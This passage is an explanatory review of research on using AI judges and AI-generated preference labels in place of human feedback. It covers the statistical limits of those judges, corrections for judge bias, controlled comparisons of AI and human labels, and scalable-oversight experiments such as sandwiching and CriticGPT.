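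A judge with high agreement can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the judge's answer key is right on 80 of them. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. On those 20 questions, a model gains a point only by making the same mistake as the judge. Model A does this 15 times and Model B does it 5 times, so the judge gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85.

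This example is extreme because it assumes that both models know everything the judge knows. But Dorner and colleagues also found strong distortion in practice when Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, judged the ten best models on MMLU. They calculated that a judge that agrees with the truth at a rate r can bias a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction, and the direction can differ between models. At 85% agreement, the judge could reverse the order of two models whose true scores are almost 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so agreement alone would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order.

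Random errors are much less harmful. In another test on MMLU, the judge gave the correct label only 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong one at random. With enough questions, it still ranked the models almost perfectly. A less accurate judge can rank models better than a more accurate one if its errors are random and the other judge's errors favour particular models.

### Where the limit does not apply

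The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. For some tasks judging is much easier, as when a proof is hard to find but easy to check. The judge can then make far fewer mistakes than the model, and the multiplier can be much larger than two. The same is true if a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge for the task.

When a judge compares answers from two equally good models, each model wins half the time. This "score" of 50% is lower than the agreement rate of any useful judge, so the theorem sets no limit. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, the correlation is twice its agreement rate minus one. At 85% agreement, the rate AI judges reached with experts on MT-Bench, the multiplier is 1.96. At 90% it would be 2.8.

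Disagreement among people also limits how many labels a judge can save. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each model wins half the comparisons and the contractors are interchangeable, the correlation between two contractors' choices is 0.46. No judge's squared correlation with a single contractor's choice can exceed 0.46, because part of the choice depends on which contractor made it. The multiplier therefore cannot exceed about 1.85, even for a judge that predicts exactly what share of contractors would prefer each answer. A developer can avoid this limit by treating a group's verdict as the truth, but each verdict then requires several labels.

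Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit applies to any cheap and biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowd workers whose labels a developer checks against experts' labels.

### How many human reviews to buy

A developer planning an evaluation usually starts from the precision it wants. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) rearranges the variance formula to give the number of human reviews needed for that precision. If an all-human study would need n* reviews, the number can fall towards n* × (1 − ρ²), but no lower, when an AI judge scores a large enough pool of answers.

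Kim's main example has a target of 200 and a squared correlation of 0.7. The developer needs 65 human reviews with 2,000 AI scores, or about 100 with 400 AI scores. It needs at least 60 however many AI scores it buys. This example is more favourable than the $1,000 budget example, where the correlation itself was 0.7 and its square was 0.49. A judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates cannot reach a squared correlation of 0.7. With such a judge, the developer would need at least 100 reviews.

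If the judge is poor, adding more AI scores saves few human reviews. For a target of 100 and a squared correlation of 0.1, doubling the pool from 200 to 400 answers reduces the human reviews from 95 to 92. With a squared correlation of 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25.

The judge may also be better at some parts of a task than others. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It therefore makes sense to send people more of the answers that the AI judges badly, but the savings are small. They reach 12.9% of human reviews when the squared correlation is 0.8 for one group of answers and 0.1 for the other, and barely exceed 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. A bad allocation can more than double the number of reviews needed. In an example with two groups of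 500 answers, the best plan needed 94 human reviews, while a plan that concentrated on the group the AI judged well needed 195 for the same precision.

All these calculations need an estimate of the correlation before the study begins, usually from a small pilot. If the pilot overestimates the correlation, the developer will buy too few human reviews. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low estimate.

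#### When the human sample differs from the test

Prediction-powered inference can fail if the answers that people label differ in kind from the answers the developer then evaluates. This easily happens by accident, because developers like to reuse human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones. If half the answers in the test are correct, this judge passes 60% of them, so its raw score is ten points too high. If 75% of the answers in the human-labelled sample are correct, the judge passes 75% of that sample, because it wrongly fails as many answers as it wrongly passes. The method estimates the judge's bias from this sample, so it subtracts nothing and the estimate stays at 60%.

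Lee and colleagues instead use a formula from medical testing, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected score = (raw score + q − 1)/(p + q − 1)

As before, p and q are the rates at which the judge recognises correct and incorrect answers. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the formula corrects a raw score of 60% to the true value of 50%, whatever the share of correct answers in the human-labelled sample. It assumes that p and q are the same for the human-labelled sample and the new answers, which may not be true if the new answers are longer, or wrong in subtler ways.

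This robustness makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers. No judge's corrected score had a lower variance than a simple average of the same number of human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini's corrected score did have a lower variance than the human average.

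AI labels may still be useful on Chatbot Arena despite this result. When half the answers are correct, a judge with equal error rates in both directions must be 85.4% accurate for this correction to do as well as using the human labels alone. With prediction-powered inference, the same judge would double the effective number of human labels. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a developer whose human-labelled sample is a random part of the test, but one who has to reuse old labels may need the correction.

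#### Accepting a little bias

Dorner and colleagues' optimality result covers only unbiased methods, so a method that accepts a small bias might be less noisy. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. To rule out implausible error rates, they keep each one within a range, calculated from the human labels, that has a 75% probability of containing the true value. The range narrows as labels accumulate.

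The mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise, fell by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. When the researchers also grouped answers by the judge's confidence, it fell by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these gains are equivalent to adding up to about 10% and 40% to the human labels, which is still far from a tenfold saving. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest.

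### Carrying the correction into training

The factor-two limit does not apply to training, because an evaluation estimates a single average, while training depends on which answers are better than others. A judge that rates every answer five points too high will bias an evaluation but do no harm in RLHF, because the reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. But if the judge overrates only long answers, the model will learn to write long answers, even if the judge's average error is zero.

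Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the logic of prediction-powered inference to direct preference optimisation (DPO). This widely used alternative to RLHF has no separate reward model. It adjusts the assistant directly, using a penalty (the loss) that is high when the assistant favours the answer the judge rejected. Xia and colleagues change the loss as follows:

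corrected loss = (average loss on AI-labelled pairs) − (weighted average, on human-labelled pairs, of loss with the AI label minus loss with the human label)

If the AI judge prefers long answers and people don't, the AI labels push the assistant towards longer answers. The second term uses the human-labelled pairs to measure how much of that push people do not support, and removes it. The correction applies separately to every change that training might make to the assistant, rather than to one average.

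The weights account for another difference between the two sets of labels. Developers often take human labels from an existing dataset, whose answers came from a different model. A pair from that dataset counts for more if the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers would have been more likely to produce it.

#### What the method assumes

Xia and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the trained assistant falls short of the best one available. Leaving out a common factor, the limit is proportional to:

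√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

Here v measures the complexity of the assistant, N and n are the numbers of AI and human labels, and ν is the rate at which the AI disagrees with people. If the AI disagrees on a quarter of pairs, the middle term is as small as it would be with four times as many human labels and no AI. A developer can't use this to calculate a saving, even though it looks more generous than a factor of two, because the formula is an upper limit with an unknown constant.

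The proof also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the assistant can represent the best behaviour under it. The answers that people labelled must include, with reasonable probability, the kinds of answer the AI labelled. If people saw only short answers, their labels cannot correct a bias that appears only in long ones. The human labels must also be correct, since the method treats them as the truth.

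A second version of the method does not use the Bradley–Terry formula. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the new assistant's answers to the old one's, and produces new answers for the AI to judge as training proceeds. Its main bias term multiplies the error in the AI's judgement by the error in the weights, so the term is small if either error is small. However, the proof that this version makes the best possible use of the data assumes that the AI's preferences converge on people's as the data grow, so it does not cover a judge with a lasting bias.

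#### How well it worked

To test the method for DPO, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the correct labels at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. They compared three assistants: one trained on this mixture without the correction, one trained on it with the correction, and one trained only on correct labels. The table gives the share of comparisons each assistant won, against the untrained assistant for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks. The last three rows give results for the setting with the least randomness in the answers.

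| Task and source of AI labels | Uncorrected mixture | Corrected | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random flips, the correction recovered between 77% and 92% of the performance lost to the bad labels. But the method is meant to correct bias, and random flips only add noise, which weakens every preference equally and reverses none.

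The last row is a better test. The small model Qwen3-1.7B supplied the AI labels, and the larger Qwen3-30B stood in for people. The two agreed on only 62% of pairs, and some of the small model's mistakes were probably consistent. Here the correction recovered about 60% of the loss. The larger model also judged the final results, so the experiment shows that the correction can move an assistant towards a chosen judge's preferences. It has not yet been tested with people's preferences.

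The main results also don't include an assistant trained only on the fifth of pairs with correct labels. The corrected assistant beat one trained on a careless mixture of labels, but a developer deciding whether to buy AI labels needs to know whether it would also beat one trained on the human labels alone.

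## Controlled comparisons of AI labels with human labels

Researchers can use statistical theory to calculate the maximum number of human labels an AI judge can save in an evaluation, but not to predict how a model will behave after training on AI labels. To find that out, they train some models on AI labels and others on human labels, then compare the results. Constitutional AI, the best-known early experiment with AI preference labels, replaced only some of the human labels. Later experiments compared AI and human labels in equal numbers or on equal budgets, or had people label only selected items.

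### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. They replaced these human labels with a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

They began with an assistant that earlier training on human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. They gave it prompts meant to provoke bad answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They then asked it to criticise its own answer under one of the principles and rewrite the answer to fix the problems. They repeated this several times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. Finally, they trained a language model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

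The next stage works like RLHF, except that a language model, not a person, compares the answers. The newly trained model writes two answers to a provocative prompt. Another language model reads the prompt, both answers and one of the principles, then responds to a multiple-choice question about which answer fits the principle better. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label, so a close comparison might be labelled 60% to 40% instead of 100% to 0%. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning follows as usual.

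Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on human comparisons of helpfulness and AI comparisons of harmlessness. They had also used human feedback to train the assistant that wrote the critiques. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) noted in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that the project did not directly compare AI labels with human ones, so it left open whether AI labels could match them.

### Equal numbers of labels

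Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared AI labels with human labels for summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took datasets in which people had already compared pairs of answers, and had an AI judge label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small language model, PaLM 2 XS. Both reward models were trained on the same prompts and answers, so any difference in the results came from the labels.

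The judge was a larger model, PaLM 2 L. Its prompt contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers used the probabilities that the model would continue with "1" or "2" as the label. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first, and adding the explanation to the prompt, consistently brought its choices closer to people's. Because the judge's choice could depend on which answer came first, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

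People graded the trained models. The baseline in the table is the same small model before reinforcement learning.

| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that graders preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers that graders preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers that graders rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. When graders directly compared the model trained on AI labels with the one trained on human labels, they preferred the former's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time. Both models wrote longer answers than the baseline, which may have swayed the graders, but both still beat it after a correction for length.

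The harmlessness result is harder to interpret. The human labels came from an older Anthropic dataset in which annotators picked the safer of two answers, while the new graders rated each answer separately. The annotators and graders may have had different standards, and the AI judge's standard may have been closer to the graders' than the annotators' was.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper than human labelling. The gains did not depend on a judge larger than the model being trained. When PaLM 2 XS labelled the summaries itself, graders preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68% of the time. In another variant, the judge replaced the reward model and scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, which keeps labels from going out of date as the model changes. Models trained this way won 74% of comparisons with the baseline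 on summaries and 66% on helpfulness. In the helpfulness test, the judge and the untrained assistant were the same model, so the improvement cannot have come from a more capable teacher.

Combining human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone, although the researchers thought other ways of combining them might work.

### What a fixed budget buys

Developers usually have a fixed budget, which buys many more AI labels than human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the two at equal cost. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) to hold helpful conversations and to summarise Reddit posts.

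The human data came from public datasets. The researchers estimated its cost at $1.30 per example, based on an Anthropic project that had paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. For the synthetic data, Tülu 3 8B, a model already trained as an assistant, generated conversations and posts in the voices of random personas, along with two answers or summaries for each. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compared each pair 32 times with the order shuffled, and the majority choice became the label. The synthetic data cost 1.02 cents per conversation and 1.94 cents per summary pair.

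| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Each model first learned to imitate the winning answers and then trained on the comparisons with DPO. For the final test, a third AI model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with answers that people had preferred in the original datasets. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

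#### Results by task

Most of the helpfulness gains from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. More data after that helped little, and at $1,000 Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that new examples from one small generator and one judge soon stop adding information.

HelpSteer3, the best human dataset for helpfulness, barely changed the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The researchers tested no helpfulness budget between those amounts, so human data could have caught up anywhere in that range with Llama and Qwen.

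On summaries, most of the gains from synthetic data came from the first $100 spent, and human data never did as well. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 examples to get back above 41%. With 12,000 examples, which cost $15,600, it reached only 53%.

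Mixing human and synthetic data did not help here either. The researchers put between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget into human data. Synthetic examples are so cheap that spending just 5% of the budget on them still buys nearly seven synthetic conversations for every human one. With these mixtures, Llama's summaries won 52–56% of comparisons, less than with either source alone. In nearly every other case, the mixtures' average result was also below that of the better single source.

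The quality of the human data varied widely. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from Reddit votes, which also reward jokes and early visibility. Even after cleaning, training on it left all three models below their untrained baselines. Lee and colleagues had also found no meaningful improvement from human or AI labels on this dataset after correcting for length.

#### What the price comparison leaves open

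The two kinds of data differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. The synthetic answers came from a model that could already behave as an assistant. The models being trained could not, so imitating thousands of well-formed answers may have helped them more than the judge's choices did. The advantage at low budgets could therefore come from the low cost of the answers rather than the labels. A developer who already has a working assistant and needs only new comparisons may see a smaller difference.

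The grading may also have favoured the synthetic summaries. The grader was instructed to check format and conciseness first, and to use coverage and accuracy only to separate summaries that passed. Models trained on human data averaged 213 tokens (short pieces of text) per summary, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues treat the shorter outputs as evidence that length alone does not explain the synthetic advantage, but that argument assumes a grader biased towards long answers, and this one was instructed to prefer short ones.

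The $1.30 price is an estimate, but varying it from $1.00 to $1.60 changed none of the main patterns. The synthetic price could be much lower. Of the $1,068 spent on conversations, $1,053 paid for the judge's 32 votes per pair. The extra votes reduce noise but not bias, and a single vote matched the majority 92% of the time. Using one vote would have cut the synthetic price to about a twentieth of a cent.

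All the models were small, and the results may not hold for a stronger generator, a stronger judge or a larger model in training.

### The same comments, labelled by people and by AI

A study of hate speech on TikTok gives a cleaner comparison of labels, though for a classifier rather than an assistant. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected German comments from political parties' accounts, aiming to detect hostility towards immigrants and distinguish it from criticism of immigration policy. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments. The test set consisted of 1,200 comments with at least three judgements each, and the training set consisted of the other 3,800, with one judgement each.

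GPT-5.2 labelled the same 3,800 comments and about 21,000 more. The table gives F1 scores for four small language models trained as classifiers. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are hostile with the share of hostile comments that the classifier flags. The scores are averaged over the hostile and non-hostile classes, and a perfect score is 1.

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
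|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

In equal numbers, AI and human labels worked about equally well, except on ModernGBERT, where the AI labels did better. The larger set of AI labels beat the human labels on three of the four classifiers.

Hakimi and colleagues put the cost at $316 for the 3,800 human training labels and $28 for the full set of AI labels, plus $6 for an AI filter that picked out comments about immigration. They calculated the human figure by spreading the cost of the whole study evenly over 5,000 comments, even though the test comments needed several judgements each. Dividing the study's cost by the number of judgements (about 8,150) instead lowers the cost of the training labels to roughly $190. The human labels then cost about seven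 times as much in total as the AI labels, rather than eleven times, although there were more than six times as many AI labels.

#### Which mistakes the classifiers made

Classifiers with similar scores can differ in the errors they make. Those trained on human labels raised an average of 2.1 false alarms for every hostile comment they missed, and those trained on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels had almost the same ratio. For classifiers trained on labels from another model, Qwen3.5, the ratio was 3.2.

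Classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They were more than 90% confident in 11–30% of their mistakes when trained on GPT-5.2 labels and 21–39% when trained on Qwen3.5 labels, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. If a platform sent only uncertain cases to human moderators, more of the mistakes would never reach them.

Some errors were consistent across AI judges. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. Changing the prompt or switching off reasoning did not solve the problem. The topic had too few comments to affect the overall scores, so a developer looking only at those scores would miss the bias.

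The wording of the task also mattered. In an early pilot, people who answered a single question about hostility agreed only slightly more often than chance. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. The same change helped GPT-5.2, which called 30% of the comments hostile when given one question and 22% when given two, close to the share in the human-labelled test set.

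### Choosing which items people label

To send people the cases that an AI judge gets wrong, a developer has to find those cases without having people label everything. Hakimi and colleagues tried active learning, which repeatedly selects the comments whose labels should improve the classifier most. None of the four versions they tried reliably beat choosing comments at random, perhaps because the AI filter had already removed the irrelevant ones.

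Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to look for mistakes in an AI judge's preference labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers. The researchers train the reward model on those labels, then measure how far its score for the chosen answer exceeds its score for the rejected one. A large gap means the label fits the general pattern, so it is probably right. A small or negative gap makes the label more doubtful, and people check a batch of these pairs. Where the gap is most negative, the method reverses the label without human review.

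The next reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The cycle then repeats. To reduce the number of human labels needed, the researchers ran it on a quarter of the dataset and had people label 4% of that quarter in each round. Over six rounds, people labelled 24% of the quarter, or 6% of the whole dataset. The last reward model then relabels the whole dataset.

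Xu and colleagues raised label accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue dataset from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the 161,000 training pairs. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. They then trained assistants on the relabelled data and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each assistant with its version before preference training.

| Source of labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
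|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected pairs were clearly more useful than the same number of random ones. The claim that 6–7% of the human labels is enough is weaker, because no one labelled anything during the experiment. The "human" answers came from the existing datasets, and the researchers had altered them first. To remove annotators' errors, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from its predictions, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. Assistants trained on the altered labels did perform better, but producing those labels required all of the original human annotation.

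The altered labels also made the task easier, because they follow a pattern that one reward model has already learned, so another can learn it from fewer examples. Real annotators are less predictable. Banerjee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 63% for the helpfulness part of the Anthropic data. If two people agree on 63% of pairs, no method can correctly predict one person's choices more than about 76% of the time. An accuracy of 90% is possible only because the researchers removed much of the disagreement. It is unknown how many labels the method would need from real annotators.

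HyPER, which Miranda and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hybrid Preferences*, chooses items for people to label by their effect on training instead of by the chance that the AI is wrong. The researchers collected both human and AI labels for the same pairs and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two. They used the results to build a model that predicts how well a mixture will work from the kinds of prompt that people label. They can then compare many mixtures without training on each, and choose the most promising. Prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern benefited most from human labels. However, the developer must first pay people to label a sample that the AI has also labelled.

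A developer can also choose which answers annotators compare. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated noisy judges comparing 100 items with hidden quality scores. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to exceed the accuracy that pairing items with similar estimated scores reached in fewer than 2,500. Pairing by estimated score depends on the results of earlier rounds, so annotators have to work in stages. The simulation ranked a fixed set of items, which is simpler than training a reward model to score new ones.

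### Giving labels different weights

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Banerjee and colleagues found a benefit from mixing human and AI labels, but a mixture can fail simply because it gives good and bad labels equal weight. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, weight each example separately. After training a reward model, they calculate, for each training example, how giving it slightly more weight would have changed the model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons. They then raise the weights of examples that would have reduced the error, lower the weights of those that would have increased it, and train again.

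One experiment used 45,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash. When all labels had equal weight, the human labels alone gave the best reward model, and adding the Gemini labels did not improve it. With learned weights, training on both sets gave a better reward model than training on the human labels alone.

The weights can also adapt general data to a specialised subject. When Driss and colleagues trained on 155,000 comparisons from Arena's users and tested on science, mathematics and coding, the average penalty was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin flip. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557. Weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion, so a developer can save compute by learning the weights on a small model and using them to train a larger one.

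This method depends on the trusted set, which contained 3,000 comparisons in one case and 6,796 in the other. If those labels share a bias with the AI judge, the weights will favour the AI's biased labels. But the trusted set may not need to be large. In one series of tests, reserving 250 of the specialist comparisons for setting the weights and training on the rest worked best.

### Deciding whose preferences to check

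An AI judge can also be more accurate for some people than for others. If it predicts the average user's preferences well but often misreads a minority, its labels will look good on average but serve that minority badly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes these differences into account when deciding where to use human labels.

The method starts with an AI model's predictions of what each person would prefer. Three other models predict the same preferences, and the method uses their answers to estimate where the first model is likely to be wrong. It then picks the comparison whose true label would bring the largest benefit. A correction counts for more if the predictions for that person are poor, or if the developer has prioritised that person's group. After each choice, the method updates its estimate for that person, so that one badly served user does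 not use up the whole budget.

With true labels for 20% of comparisons, training closed 75–86% of the gap in average accuracy between a model trained only on AI predictions and one trained only on true labels. The best competing method closed 50–59%. The gap was small, so this advantage amounted to only 0.3–0.5 points on a 100-point scale.

The priorities strongly affected the labels. When a group containing 10% of people counted double, with no extra weight for badly served users, it received more than a third of the human labels. The quality of its labels rose by 9–10 points, while average quality across everyone fell. But the priorities made little difference after training. In the two datasets where Ding and colleagues varied them, no accuracy measure changed by more than 0.13 points for people whose comparisons were in the training data. Directing human labels to a group may therefore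 help that group less than the quality of its labels suggests.

The "people" in the training data were fictional personas with AI-generated preferences. In a small test, 13 human raters judged how well the models' answers suited these personas. The method's answers had about the same average rank as those of a model trained on every true label, but they ranked first less often (27% of the time, compared with 38%).

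### What "as good as human labels" means

Earlier human judgements helped to produce many of these AI labels. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts for their judge and used the one that agreed best with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. Hakimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 instructions that they had already improved by testing them on people. Many AI judges have also been post-trained, often with human feedback. The saving is still real for a developer, because someone has already paid for the older labels. But the experiments measure how well AI labels replace additional human labels, and provide little evidence about what would happen if people had never labelled anything similar.

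These comparisons also depend on the quality of the human labels. Most of the labels came from crowdworkers, and several studies used labels that were years old. AI labels that match them may still be worse than labels from careful experts. In the hate-speech study, an expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them, so a classifier that copied the crowd perfectly would still differ from the expert on about one comment in eight.

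A test set can also hide differences. Banerjee and colleagues measured their models against answers that people had preferred in older datasets. A model that already beats those answers 88% of the time has little room to improve its score. Stronger reference answers might separate human and synthetic data more clearly, or even change which ranks higher at high budgets.

When an AI model does the final grading, it may share biases with the AI judge that produced the labels. If both rate confident answers higher than people do, training on the AI labels will make the assistant more confident, and the grader will count this as an improvement. Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using Claude to grade models trained on GPT-4o's labels. Banerjee and colleagues also used different models for labelling and grading, and two of the researchers checked 50 of the grader's decisions per task.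 The grader agreed with them 66–78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. With only 50 decisions per task, each of these rates could be off by more than ten points, so the check might miss a modest shared bias.

The strongest evidence therefore comes from Lee and colleagues' study of summaries and dialogue and Hakimi and colleagues' study of hate speech, because people made the final judgement in both. Both found that AI labels could do about as well as ordinary annotators' labels and cost much less. But most people can judge a summary of a Reddit post or the tone of a comment. If the available people cannot judge a task, the developer has no reliable human labels for choosing the AI judge's prompt or checking its results.

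## Experiments on helping people judge work they cannot check alone

A model can explain terms, point out flaws or argue both sides to help people judge work they cannot check alone. Researchers need tasks with known answers to tell whether this help makes people more accurate or only more confident.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed choosing a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the outcome only at the end. Cotra called the design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

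In one of Cotra's examples, people who speak English but barely any French try to train a translation model as good as one trained by people fluent in both languages. Cotra expected the less capable group to need help such as models that explain technical terms and ways of splitting a problem among many people.

The experts have to stay out of the training because the design simulates a future in which no human expert can check the model. A business owner who hires a lawyer to help write a contract has a similar problem, since only the owner understands the business and what the contract should achieve, and only the lawyer knows the law. An owner with legal training would probably write a better contract than the two of them together.

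Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The questions, each with four possible answers, came from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15–30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

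| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, unaided | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did about ten points better than the model alone, so they were contributing something. They also did better than four unaided people voting together. On QuALITY, that vote was hardly more accurate than a single unaided person, which suggests that hiring more people could not have replaced the model's help.

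The experiment measured accuracy, but the time limit on QuALITY allows a rough estimate of labour. Four assisted people together took at most 20 minutes on a question, about as long as one person needs to read the story. The published expert estimate comes from a team of readers without a time limit, who were more accurate but needed far more time. MMLU questions had no time limit and conversations averaged 10.9 turns, so an assisted answer there probably took longer than an unaided one.

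Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each test for being too skilled. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, better than the assisted groups of four. Excluding them made sense because sandwiching needs judges who lack some of the model's skills. But a developer who could find such people would have got more accurate answers by hiring them than by giving ordinary judges an assistant.

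The assistant also made people overconfident. When the combined vote on an MMLU question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. They also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could see which ways of using the assistant worked. Nobody could give them that feedback on a task people cannot check.

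The result also depends on the use of a model from 2022. Llama 3 70B, which Dorner and colleagues used as a judge, answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly on its own, about the same share as the four assisted people.

### AI critique

A model can also review an answer and list possible flaws, leaving a person to decide which are real. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), on the kind of work the company's contractors were judging. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to comment on code written by ChatGPT.

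The researchers trained the critic with RLHF, using contractors' ratings of critiques. Contractors can't easily rate a critique if they don't know what is wrong with the code, so for most of the training data the contractors first inserted subtle bugs and recorded them. They could then check whether a critique had found the bug. Collecting the data took several months, so the critic itself required a good deal of human labour.

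CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the difference to people writing fewer comments and not knowing particular software libraries. They also expect that some people could outperform the model.

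CriticGPT raised many more false alarms than people did, including trivial complaints and reports of bugs that did not exist. The researchers could adjust the number of false alarms by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing one with a formula that rewards extra comments. Increasing the reward leads to more bugs being caught but also more false alarms.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those of unaided people, and their rate of false alarms fell between the two. The contractors therefore added little to the number of bugs CriticGPT found, but they removed some of its false complaints, which matters if a developer trains on the verdicts.

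#### Time per review

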